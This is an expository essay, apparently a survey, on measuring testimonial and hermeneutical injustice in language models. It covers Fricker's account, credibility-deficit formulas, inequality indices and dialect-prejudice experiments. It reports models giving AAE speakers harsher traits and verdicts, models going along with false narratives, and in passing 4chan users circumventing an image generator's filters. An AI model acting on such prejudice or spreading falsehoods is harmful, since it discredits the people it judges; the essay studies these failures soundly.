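# Measuring testimonial and hermeneutical injustice in language models

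## The two injustices and the problem of measuring them

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, who hold knowledge, pass it on and try to make sense of their own lives. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two kinds in a 2007 book. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make an important experience understood because society lacks the concepts for it and their group had too little part in shaping its shared concepts. Fricker was writing about dealings between people, but researchers have since applied both ideas to large language models, and some want to measure these injustices there.

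People described epistemic injustice before the term existed. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, points to Sojourner Truth, who said in 1867 that men could not bear a woman saying anything about a man, and to Anna Julia Cooper, who wrote in 1892 about the silencing of Black women in the American South. Work on AI mostly uses Fricker's vocabulary, so her definitions come first.

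### Testimonial injustice

*Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of Fricker's (2007) book, takes its main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a childhood accident. When the prosecutor asks why he did so many chores for her without pay, Robinson answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her. The all-white jury will not accept a Black man's pity for a white girl and convicts him. It matters to Fricker that the jurors really believe he is guilty. Prejudice has distorted their judgment of him as a speaker, so they fail to see that he is telling the truth.

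Fricker therefore defines the central case of testimonial injustice as a credibility deficit caused by a hearer's identity prejudice. A deficit occurs when the hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence about the speaker warrants, but a deficit alone is not enough. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up the man she is talking to, finds his name listed under medical sciences, and discounts his views on moral philosophy. He is an ethicist whom a medical department employs. Fricker calls the mistake innocent and does not count it as testimonial injustice, even if it came from a hopelessly careless web search.

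The ethicist lacks prejudice. As McWilliams summarizes Fricker's account, a prejudice is a judgment that resists counter-evidence, and it becomes ethically culpable when bad feeling toward the group drives the resistance. Relying on a stereotype is not wrong in itself, because a hearer who meets a stranger has little else to go on, and some generalizations about who knows what are reliable.

Several details in the chapter also apply to language models. Fricker counts writing as testimony, and her example is a panel of journal referees whose dogmatic dislike of a research method leads them to give too little credit to authors who use it. A speaker's accent can also affect credibility, especially in a one-off exchange. Prejudice tends to raise or lower credibility slightly, which is sometimes enough to determine whether the hearer believes the speaker, but Fricker does not expect an accent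 to make a hearer reject something manifestly believable. She calls the injustice incidental when the prejudice is confined to one setting, as with the referees, and systematic when it affects a person in many areas of life, as racial prejudice does at work, at school, in politics and in the courts.

People can also give a speaker too much credibility. Fricker holds that a single case of credibility excess does the speaker no testimonial injustice, though a lifetime of it might. Pettigrew (2023), in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, reports an opposing argument by Emmalon Davis and Jennifer Lackey that excess can wrong someone, as when people trust an Asian-American student's answer to a math problem more than a white student's.

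A hearer judges a speaker's credibility by competence (whether the speaker is likely to know) and sincerity (whether the speaker is likely to be truthful). Pettigrew uses Fricker's examples to show that prejudice can affect either judgment separately. The jury thinks Tom Robinson is lying, though nobody doubts that he knows what happened. In Fricker's other example, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood tells Herbert Greenleaf her correct suspicion that Tom Ripley murdered Greenleaf's son Dickie, who was expected to marry her. Greenleaf answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He does not think she is lying, but he thinks she formed her belief by a bad method.

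Pettigrew further divides doubts about competence into three kinds. A hearer may think that a speaker uses a poor method, uses a good method badly, or has had less access to the evidence than she really has. A test that measured only how knowledgeable a speaker seems would detect Greenleaf's treatment of Sherwood but could miss the jury's treatment of Robinson.

### Hermeneutical injustice

Hermeneutical injustice can occur before anyone has decided whether to believe the speaker. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in the physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s. *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (Clanchy, 2023) retells her story from a memoir by Susan Brownmiller. A distinguished professor kept touching Wood, and once cornered her in an elevator and kissed her. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment insurance,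 an investigator asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were "personal," and he denied the claim.

Wood then told her story to a women's group around Lin Farley, who taught at Cornell, and several others recognized it from their own lives. The group decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for what they would discuss. Someone suggested "sexual harassment." According to Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment*, Farley later defined the term in print as unsolicited male behavior that asserts a woman's sex role over her function as a worker.

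Wood could still have said that the professor made her uncomfortable. Clanchy explains what this description lacked using Rachel Fraser's idea that a concept fits a speaker's purpose if the hearer will draw the right conclusions from it. The investigator was unlikely to conclude from "he made me feel uncomfortable" that Wood had suffered a serious wrong and deserved her insurance, but he might well have concluded this from "he sexually harassed me." Fürst (2023), in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, adds that a public concept of this sort helps the person who has had the experience to understand its causes and moral weight, and also lets people who have never had the experience grasp it.

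A gap in concepts can be bad luck rather than an injustice, as when a new disease appears and neither patients nor doctors have a name for it. Fricker considers the gap that hindered Wood an injustice because of how it came about. Women at the time had a subordinate place, or none, in journalism, politics, universities and the law, where people make and spread new concepts. Fricker calls this exclusion hermeneutical marginalization. People also try hardest to understand what it serves them to understand, and the men who dominated those professions had nothing to gain from a concept of sexual harassment.

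Clanchy sets the account out as four conditions: a person has an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone; a gap in the shared concepts defeats the attempt; the gap results from the marginalization of some group; and the person belongs to that group. Rival accounts drop or loosen some of these conditions, including the requirement that a concept be missing. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) keeps the gap and the marginalization distinct in its formulas. It represents hermeneutical injustice as a shortfall in access to shared interpretive resources, and marginalization as a shortfall in taking part in the practices that produce them.

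Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice purely structural, meaning that no particular person commits it. The investigator may have listened to Wood in good faith. A person can also suffer both injustices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of women who had postpartum depression before medicine recognized it. They struggled to explain a condition that nobody understood, and husbands and doctors who were prejudiced against women discounted what they did manage to say.

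### Where a language model comes in

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first fit these probabilities to an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then train the model further on people's judgments about which answers are better, so that it works as a helpful assistant. Users and researchers query the finished model by typing in text, called a prompt.

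Fricker's definitions involve a speaker, a hearer and a shared stock of concepts, and a model can be involved at more than one of these points. Saying that a model "hears" or "weighs" something is shorthand, but its output can present a claim as more or less likely to be true whether or not the model believes anything.

Both injustices could arise when a user describes their own situation and the model's answer depends on how much credibility the output gives their account. For example, a woman who reports chest pain may get advice about heart attacks or advice about stress. Testimonial injustice could occur if the output gives her account less credibility because of an identity cue, meaning anything in the prompt that signals her group. Hermeneutical injustice could occur if she describes something real in terms from which the model does not produce the right conclusions. There is a human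 parallel in health care. *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker, 2017) discusses work by Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd on ill people, who can often describe their illness well in everyday words, though those words play little part in clinical decisions.

A model weighs a third party's words when, for example, a lawyer asks it to summarize witness statements or an official asks it whether an asylum seeker's written account is consistent. Its position is close to that of the jury in Lee's novel, except that the witness is usually absent and cannot rephrase or object. The obvious danger is testimonial injustice, but hermeneutical injustice is also possible when an account depends on a concept that only the witness's community uses.

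*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) counts it as testimonial injustice when models downrank, mistranslate or fail to recognize contributions in non-dominant languages. That is a broad use of the term. Downranking can express a judgment of credibility, but a mistranslation changes what the person said. McWilliams lists misinterpretation due to prejudice as a separate phenomenon, which Andrew Peet named interpretive injustice.

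When a user asks what a community believes or why it is protesting, the model describes a group, and there may be no testimony from a member for it to discount. Its answer can still lead to testimonial injustice if readers trust a disparaging description and then give members of the group less credibility than they deserve. Hermeneutical injustice is the more direct concern, because the answers add to the ideas that people draw on. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) discusses one form of this, "generative hermeneutical erasure," in which AI suppresses conceptual differences and so erodes ways of making sense of experience that people used to trust. The test questions include "What gives life to the body?", which different traditions answer differently.

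### Four kinds of generative epistemic injustice

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of epistemic injustice, two testimonial and two hermeneutical, by how the harm comes about.

*Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model reproduces and magnifies prejudiced views from its training data. It depends on the model having a credibility excess, meaning that people trust its output over the group it discredits. Kay and colleagues' example is a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In January 2023, GPT-3.5 went along with 80 of the 100 false narratives NewsGuard gave it, and in March GPT-4 went along with all 100. One text repeated the claim that the bereaved families of the 2018 Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors." Kay and colleagues concede that the test was a simulation of misinformation and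 not an authentic case of injustice. NewsGuard counted how often two early models complied with a request for falsehoods, which is quite different from measuring how much credibility a model gives to anyone.

*Manipulative testimonial injustice* occurs when people deliberately use a model to discredit others, as when 4chan users shared a guide to getting racist propaganda past the filters of Bing Image Creator. This category fits poorly with Fricker's own view, because she insists in her 2017 essay that testimonial injustice is never deliberate. Ripley knows that Marge Sherwood has grounds for suspicion, and he plays on Greenleaf's sexism to keep him from seeing it, but Greenleaf is the one who commits the testimonial injustice, because he sincerely misjudges her. By that standard, the people making the propaganda are in Ripley's position, and any testimonial injustice is committed later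 by those who believe it.

*Hermeneutical ignorance* occurs when a model lacks the interpretive frameworks needed to represent some human experience. Kay and colleagues cite images from the image generator Midjourney in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors smile at the camera like modern Americans taking a selfie.

In *hermeneutical access injustice*, the harm is unequal access to information. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Kay and colleagues class this as hermeneutical because it affects people as receivers of knowledge. Fricker's 2017 essay instead treats an unfair share of education, expert advice or information as a distributive injustice, different in kind from being unable to make an experience understood.

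The same paper outlines a way to measure a model's tendency to amplify testimonial injustice. Researchers would begin by asking members of an affected group which popular narratives discredit them. They would then turn those narratives into prompts and use automated attacks to test at scale whether the model repeats them. Finally, they would ask the group's members to judge whether the outputs amount to testimonial injustice and how serious it is. Kay and colleagues consider this last step indispensable because they think nobody can evaluate an epistemic injustice from a machine's behavior without human judgment. They also suggest searching training data for the same narratives to learn which websites carry them most often. The paper reports no results from either proposal.

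### From an idea to a procedure

Any such project has to use something a researcher can record to measure something nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call the unobservable thing the construct and the procedure that stands in for it the operationalization. Suppose a teacher wants to know how well her pupils understand what they read, so she has each of them read a page aloud and counts the words they get right in a minute. Understanding is the construct and the word count is the operationalization. Validity is the degree to which a procedure measures the construct it is said to measure. Even if the teacher counts correctly, her procedure may have low validity, because a pupil with a stammer may understand the whole page and score badly, while another may pronounce every word and understand none of it.

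To measure testimonial injustice, researchers usually start with a matched pair of prompts that have the same content and differ only in the identity cue, such as one complaint written in two dialects. They record the difference between the model's two outputs, called the counterfactual gap. This gap captures only part of the construct, which involves how far the speaker deserves belief, how far the model's output credits them, and whether prejudice explains the shortfall. For hermeneutical injustice, a researcher might test whether a model can recognize and use a concept that matters to some group, and would then have to find out separately whether the group's exclusion explains the failure.

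Fricker doubted that there is a precise science of how much credibility a hearer owes a speaker. Quaresmini and colleagues still measure each injustice as a distance between an ideal condition and the actual one. They call their quantities proxies and leave open what makes the underlying relations between people wrongful.

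## A credibility deficit as a number

In the template of Quaresmini and colleagues, the ideal condition for testimony is that a hearer gives a speaker as much credibility as the speaker's reliability deserves. The actual condition is the credibility the hearer gives. If *r* is the reliability and *c* is the credibility given, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the deficit is the distance between them, |*r* − *c*|. For example, if a witness is right nine times out of ten and a hearer treats her as right six times out of ten, the deficit is 0.3.

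Computer scientists already measure unfairness in a similar way, by recording how far a system departs from a rule such as equal acceptance rates for men and women. Quaresmini and colleagues subtract different quantities. They also hold that a deficit is an injustice only if it is systematic and shaped by identity prejudice, which the subtraction cannot show.

### Where r and c come from

The two quantities come from a model of how new technologies spread, presented in *The Epistemic Dimension of Algorithmic Fairness* (Villa, Quaresmini and colleagues, 2025). In the model, people in a network decide whether to buy an electric car, each influenced by neighbors who already own one. Individual reliability is how much everyone else should believe a person, and relational credibility is how much one particular hearer does believe that person. A speaker therefore has one reliability but a separate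 credibility with each hearer. The network is "epistemically fair" when every speaker's credibilities all equal that speaker's reliability. People in a fair network can still trust an engineer more than a novelist about batteries, because the engineer is more reliable on that subject.

For 168 respondents to a European transport survey, Villa and colleagues assigned reliability semi-randomly according to education, rather than measuring it. They then computed credibility with a rule they chose, which halves a speaker's reliability once for each marginalized group the speaker belongs to and undoes a halving when the hearer belongs to the same group. In one illustration, a well-educated respondent with a reliability of 0.8 has a credibility of 0.8 with a neighbor of the same gender and income, and 0.2 with a neighbor who shares neither. The deficit of 0.6 in the second case follows from the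 halving rule. To study an actual hearer, researchers must know the speaker's reliability *r* beforehand and measure the credibility *c*.

The 2025 and 2026 papers also treat excess differently. In their proofs, Villa and colleagues use the difference *r* − *c*, which is positive for a deficit and negative for an excess. The 2026 template takes the absolute value, so an excess of 0.1 gets the same score as a deficit of 0.1. Quaresmini and colleagues describe testimonial injustice only as the case where *c* falls below *r*, and they leave the modeling of excess to future work.

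### The deficit and the counterfactual gap

Researchers often don't know how reliable a speaker is, but they can still measure the counterfactual gap, which requires no value for *r*. The two measures are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a model reads statements from members of two groups, A and B, and gives each a credence, meaning a probability that it is true. Its average credence is 0.76 for A's statements and 0.62 for B's, a gap of 0.14. Each group's credibility deficit also depends on how often its members are right.

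| | Reliability (A, B) | Credence (A, B) | *r* − *c* (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right 80% of the time | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.76, 0.62 | 0.04, 0.18 | 0.14 |
| B right only 62% of the time | 0.80, 0.62 | 0.76, 0.62 | 0.04, 0 | 0.14 |
| Both right half the time | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.62 | −0.26, −0.12 | 0.14 |

If both groups are right 80% of the time, the model underrates both, and it underrates B far more. If B is instead right only 62% of the time, B has no deficit, but the gap is unchanged. In general, the gap equals A's reliability minus B's, plus B's deficit minus A's. It therefore equals the difference in deficits only when the groups are equally reliable.

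A matched pair largely secures that condition. Its two statements have the same content, so they are true or false together, and across a set of pairs the two groups are right equally often. But some cues are evidence of who is likely to know. If one member of a pair describes the speaker as a cardiologist and the other as a plumber, a model that gives more credence to the cardiologist's statement about chest pain is responding as a sensible hearer would, even though the experimenter wrote the same statement for both.

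When both groups are right half the time, both have a credibility excess. The absolute-value formula then gives A a score of 0.26 and B a score of 0.12, which ranks A as worse treated even though the model gives A more unearned trust. Keeping the sign avoids this. The gap also has a weakness, because it is zero whenever a model treats two groups alike, however badly. If a model gave everyone a credence of 0.5 when everyone was right 80% of the time, the gap would be zero but each group would have a deficit of 0.3.

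Averages can also hide a deficit. Suppose B's members make ten statements, eight of them true, and the model gives each true statement a credence of 0.75 and each false one a credence of 1. The average credence is 0.8, which matches B's reliability, yet the model has underrated every true statement and been certain of both false ones. Researchers can detect this if they know which statements are true and report the results for true and false statements separately.

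### Inequality indices

A deficit describes one speaker or one group. To describe a platform with many users, Quaresmini and colleagues borrow indices that economists use for the distribution of income. The best known, the Gini index, is the average difference between two randomly chosen people's shares, divided by twice the mean share. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as a few people hold more of the total.

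If four speakers have credibilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75. Comparing each speaker with all four, including themselves, gives 16 comparisons. The difference is 0.3 in eight of them and 0 in the other eight, so the average difference is 0.15. Dividing this by twice the mean, or 1.5, gives a Gini index of 0.1.

That calculation does not use the speakers' reliability. The index is 0.1 whether the two speakers given 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and so get the credibility they deserve, or right 90% of the time, and so each have a deficit of 0.3. If a hearer gave all four speakers 0.6 when they all deserved 0.9, the index would be 0, its value for perfect equality.

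One could apply the Gini index to the deficits themselves, but it would then measure how concentrated they are, not how large. If all four speakers have a reliability of 0.9, their deficits are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and the index is 0.5. Deficits of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01 also give 0.5, because the formula divides by the mean. If nobody has a deficit, the mean is zero and the index is undefined.

Most of the other indices describe the shape of the inequality in more detail. The Hoover index is the share of the total that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal, which is also 0.1 for the four speakers. The Jain index measures evenness and equals 1 when everyone is equal. The generalized entropy and Atkinson indices have an adjustable setting that can give more weight to differences near the bottom of the distribution, and generalized entropy can also give more weight to differences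 near the top. Two ratios compare groups directly. One compares the top tenth with the bottom 40%, and the other compares the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

Only the Dissimilarity index depends on group membership. It measures the extent to which two groups occupy different positions in the distribution. It is 1 if the two speakers at 0.9 are men and the two at 0.6 are women, and 0 if each level has one man and one woman. The Gini index is 0.1 in both cases.

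Quaresmini and colleagues tried the indices on a simulated social network of 100 users in two equal groups, whose opinions started near opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. Over 50 steps, each user's opinion moved toward those of the users they gave attention to, while keeping some attachment to its starting point. In one run the platform did not intervene. In a second it periodically raised the influence of everyone in group A by half, and in a third it did the same for a randomly chosen half of the users. Both boosts made attention more unequal, as measured by the Gini index, and the random boost did so more. But the Dissimilarity index rose substantially only when the platform boosted group A, because attention then depended on group membership. Someone using only the Gini index would have judged the random boost the worse policy.

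The simulation also applied the indices to users' opinions. Those results are harder to interpret because an opinion of 0.8 is not more of a good thing than an opinion of 0.2. The ratio of the top fifth to the bottom fifth was 2.33 with no intervention and 2.67 after the boost to group A. But group A's opinions started near 0, and pulling everyone toward 0 inflates this ratio. Boosting group B would probably have lowered it. The simulated users have no reliability values, so the simulation measures inequality in attention and opinion but does not compute a credibility deficit for anyone.

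### Excess credibility and scarce credibility

The template treats the speaker's own credibility deficit as the sign of testimonial injustice, but some philosophers think a speaker can suffer this injustice without one.

Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, describes a research team in which the men judge their women colleagues exactly as the evidence warrants but overrate themselves and one another, so they side with the man whenever a woman and a man disagree. Suppose everyone on the team has a reliability of 0.8, and the men credit women with 0.8 and men, including themselves, with 0.95. The women's deficit is zero. Now suppose a woman and a man give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand, and their errors are independent. If both had a credibility of 0.8, Bayes' rule would give her answer a probability of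 0.5. With the man's credibility at 0.95, that probability drops to about 0.17.

The deficit misses this case if it is measured only for the women, but the counterfactual gap detects it, because the same statement gets 0.15 more credibility when a man makes it. This suggests reporting both measures for everyone in the exchange.

Lackey uses the case to argue against Fricker's view that credibility, unlike wealth or health care, is not in short supply. Fricker concludes that there is no puzzle about how to distribute it, because the hearer simply matches it to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Lackey replies that credibility is in short supply in some disputes. When a woman reports that an acquaintance raped her during their only sexual encounter, and he reports that they had consensual sex several times, one of them is almost certainly lying, so crediting him means discrediting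 her. Lackey does not extend this to every disagreement, since two people who differ about whether a restaurant is open can both be credible, as one of them may have made an innocent mistake.

*Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025), which reconstructs testimony in Bayesian terms, finds two notions of credibility at work in the debate over whether credibility is scarce, and concludes that the answer depends on which notion the disputants accept. A hearer can regard two scientists as both reliable 80% of the time, or both 95%, because rating one higher doesn't require rating the other lower. But if the scientists give contradictory answers, the probabilities of those answers cannot add up to more than 1. A study that asks a model how trustworthy each speaker is could therefore reach a different verdict on the same behavior than a study that asks how likely each answer is.

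Credibility is scarce in the model of electric-car buyers, because a person buys once neighbors who own an electric car hold a large enough share of the credibility the person gives to all neighbors. Halving everyone's credibility therefore has no effect, but raising the credibility of neighbors without electric cars reduces the influence of those who have them. Villa and colleagues ran a version with 20 people and a policymaker who offered incentives. Everyone had bought an electric car after seven steps when all were equally credible, after eight when the early adopters were less credible than the rest, and after six when they were more credible. Quaresmini and colleagues likewise accept that on platforms where users compete for attention, giving some people more credibility than they have earned can cause a deficit for others.

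Lackey also counts some credibility excesses as wrongs to the people who receive them, as when others insult a man by assuming he is an expert on drugs because he is Black. An absolute-value formula includes such excesses, while a deficit clipped at zero leaves them out. But the formula adds excesses and deficits into one total, where they can't be told apart. Reporting them in separate columns would preserve both.

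Lackey also has an argument about the choice of benchmark. Fricker asks hearers to follow the evidence, whereas under the template they should match the speaker's actual reliability. Lackey points out that a hearer may have the evidence he has only because he avoided the rest. For example, a man may think little of the women in his department because his sexism keeps him from reading their work. Lackey thinks he still wrongs them, because he should have had better evidence. A reliability benchmark gets this case right, since it registers the women's deficit regardless of what he has read. It is less fair to a hearer who has looked carefully and found only misleading evidence, because he also leaves a deficit despite having done nothing wrong.

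### Injustice with exactly the right credibility

Lackey's women lose arguments, whereas Luzzi, in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, describes speakers whom everyone believes. In an imaginary society, a prejudiced majority thinks that members of a minority tell the truth and have true beliefs, but never hold those beliefs for good reasons. Selma, who belongs to the minority, tells Hosni that there is a barn in the field by the petrol station. Hosni believes her as readily as he would anyone else, but denies that she knows the barn is there.

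Luzzi concedes that some versions of the story are far-fetched, including one in which a divine being arranges for the minority's justified beliefs to be true only by luck. He finds a more familiar version in mansplaining, when a man accepts a woman's claim and then explains to her why it is true. Such cases refute Fricker if credibility means being taken to speak the truth, since Selma then has all she is due, but not if it means being taken to speak from knowledge, since she then has a deficit. Either way, a test that records only the probability a model assigns to Selma's claim would show no deficit and no gap. Researchers would also have to ask the model whether the speaker knows the claim or has good grounds for it.

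In a later paper, *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, Luzzi (2023) gives up the idea that defining credibility as knowledge would rescue Fricker's account. Luzzi imagines Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent, whose colleague Alex has equally strong prejudices against Black people and in favor of upper-class people. When Kelly says that a defendant must be withholding information, Alex believes it and takes Kelly to know it, just as the evidence warrants. Luzzi holds that Alex still treats Kelly unjustly, because prejudice shaped the judgment. A colleague who reached the same judgment without prejudice would have behaved better.

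One might object that Alex has merely been lucky. Fricker thinks a hearer can avoid testimonial injustice by correcting for a prejudice, and here something else corrects for it. Luzzi answers that what corrects for it is a second moral flaw in Alex, not luck, and that two such flaws do not cancel out morally as they do arithmetically. He answers the complaint that an exact balance must be rare by arguing that people belong to many groups at once, so several prejudices may roughly offset one another.

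Whether or not Kelly has suffered an injustice, the case shows why experimenters need to vary each cue separately. Kelly's deficit is zero, but well-chosen matched pairs would expose both prejudices. Suppose Kelly's reliability is 0.8, and each prejudice moves Alex's judgment by 0.1. An equally reliable white lawyer with the same accent would get 0.9, and an equally reliable Black lawyer with an ordinary accent would get 0.7. Comparing Kelly with a white lawyer who had an ordinary accent would reveal neither prejudice, since both lawyers would get 0.8.

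### What a test on a language model needs

To compute a deficit for a language model, researchers need claims they know to be true or false, a credence from the model for each claim or speaker, and an identity cue they can change while everything else stays the same.

The claims must also be ones the model cannot settle from its training. If a speaker says Paris is the capital of France, the model will assign a probability close to 1 regardless of how credible it finds the speaker. It also helps to ask the model separately how reliable the speaker is.

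*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with all of these features. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, and a model has to judge which urn a colored chip came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its color, truthfully 80% of the time, but the model is not told that figure. The model first gives an estimate of the reporter's reliability, then uses the report to update its judgment of the urn. Only the description of the reporter varies, from "another participant" to "a Black male professor" or "a white elementary school girl."

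Bayes' rule determines how much each answer should change a listener's belief. If 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, 70% of those in the blue urn are blue, and the two urns are initially equally likely, then a report of "red" from someone with a reliability of 0.8 should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. A reliability of 0.5 leaves it at 50%, because a report that is as likely to be false as true carries no information about the urn.

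Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 games in English on ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna at high reasoning effort showed the widest racial difference. Across all sessions, its stated estimates of reporters' reliability averaged 0.78 for those described as white and 0.69 for those described as Black. The true figure was 0.8, so the deficits are 0.02 and 0.11, a gap of 0.09.

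The gap is more secure than the deficits. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random and kept the urns, chips and reports identical, so only the descriptions can account for the difference. The deficits assume that 0.8 is the right answer, but the model had no evidence to work that out. Fricker's standard of matching the evidence doesn't make clear what a model should say about a stranger's honesty, and 0.7 or 0.9 might be as defensible as 0.8.

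The averages also hide two opposite tendencies. The model gave a reliability of exactly 0.5, which amounts to ignoring the report, in 46% of sessions with a reporter described as Black and 9% of sessions with one described as white. In the remaining sessions, it rated reporters described as Black slightly higher, at 0.85 against 0.81. Almost no answers in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests that answering 0.5 was a separate choice rather than the extreme of gradually increasing distrust. Lackey anticipated something like this in people, arguing that the worst testimonial injustices may come from failing to assess a speaker's credibility at all.

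For one pair of descriptions, the two tendencies canceled out, much as Alex's prejudices do. The model discarded the Black male professor's report in 27% of sessions and the white male professor's in 10%, yet both had an average reliability of 0.77. The pattern varied across models. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report and rated reporters described as Black slightly higher than those described as white, at 0.92 against 0.89 with low reasoning effort. Both figures are above 0.8, so by the formula both groups had a credibility excess. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, also at low effort, discarded reports from reporters described as white more often than those from reporters described as Black.

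*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures a model's reliance on a source by its behavior rather than by the reliability it states when asked. The model reads a group conversation in which several sources give numerical estimates, then produces its own. The Source Preference Index records how far the model's estimate moves from the average of the other sources toward one particular source. If the others average 100, the source says 140 and the model answers 110, the index is 0.25. A simple average of four sources would give each the same weight, so a researcher who knew that the four were equally reliable could read a lower index as a credibility deficit. The experiments varied how the source presented its estimate, along with cues such as authority and conflicts of interest. To test for testimonial injustice, researchers would hold the presentation fixed and change the identity cue.

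## What models conclude about a speaker from dialect

Researchers have often used dialect as the identity cue when testing language models for prejudice. Dialect is a covert cue, because a reader can infer the speaker's group from it without seeing the group named. It also suits matched pairs, since people can say the same thing in two dialects. In most of these tests, models attributed worse traits to speakers of low-prestige dialects or to texts written in them. A hearer who thinks a speaker is uneducated may or may not disbelieve what the speaker says, and few of the tests checked whether models did.

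### The matched-guise technique

Psychologists devised the method for human listeners. In 1960 Wallace Lambert and colleagues played recordings to students in Montreal and asked them to rate each speaker's personality. Some speakers were bilingual and had read the same passage once in French and once in English, but the students did not know they were hearing these people twice. If students rated a speaker's two recordings, or "guises," differently, the cause was their attitude to the language, not the voice or the message.

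Later researchers used the technique to compare African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with Standard American English (SAE). In an experiment by King and colleagues, people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be less trustworthy and more criminal in AAE than in SAE. That comes close to testimonial injustice, since an alibi is a claim that a hearer can accept or reject.

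In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models and called it matched guise probing. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream," and its translation changes "I be" to "I am." Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be," and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.

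For each adjective, they computed a score by dividing its probability after the AAE version of a tweet by its probability after the SAE version, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging the results over all the tweets. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the SAE version, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69. Equal probabilities would give 0, and the reverse ratio would give −0.69. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. Because the score depends only on the ratios, a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% counts as much as a rise from 1% to 2%.

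### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to the GPT-4 of June 2023. Developers have since replaced all of them, so the results don't describe current models, but later researchers built on the method.

The adjectives came from studies in which American students picked the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups, first in 1933 and most recently in 2012. The five adjectives that GPT-2 associated most strongly with AAE were "dirty," "stupid," "rude," "ignorant" and "lazy." For GPT-4 they were "suspicious," "aggressive," "loud," "rude" and "ignorant." When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting a tweet, GPT-4's top five were all complimentary and included "intelligent" and "brilliant." The models' associations with AAE were more negative than the stereotypes the students reported in 1933, based on crowdworkers'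 ratings of how favorable each adjective is. The comparison is loose because the students were describing a whole group and the models were completing a sentence about the writer of one tweet.

In a second experiment, the models matched tweets to 84 occupations. They associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations that the models associated more strongly with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and this relation accounted for about a fifth of the variation in prestige. GPT-3.5, which linked AAE mainly to music and entertainment, was the only model in which the relation was not statistically significant.

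The researchers also ran hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet, presented as the defendant's statement. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose tweet was in AAE and 62.1% of those whose tweet was in SAE. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder and asked the models to choose between life and death, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers to death. The setting resembles Tom Robinson's trial, but Robinson told the jury what had happened. A tweet about bad dreams makes no claim about a crime, so the models had no testimony to believe or disbelieve. Their verdicts show that dialect affected decisions made without relevant evidence.

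Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects or against departures from SAE could explain the results, and found that neither did so adequately. Single features of AAE grammar, such as "be" for habitual actions, were enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

Larger models were better at predicting AAE text, yet they had stronger covert stereotypes and weaker overt ones. Training on human feedback mainly changed the overt stereotypes. On a scale from −2 to 2, their favorability rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which was not trained this way, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which was. The favorability of the covert stereotypes rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that may help explain this difference: reward models, which score a model's answers during such training, often scored SAE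 higher than AAE.

### Judging two speakers at once

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, put two writers into the same prompt, one using standard German and the other a dialect. They paired each of 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with a standard German translation that a native speaker had corrected. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

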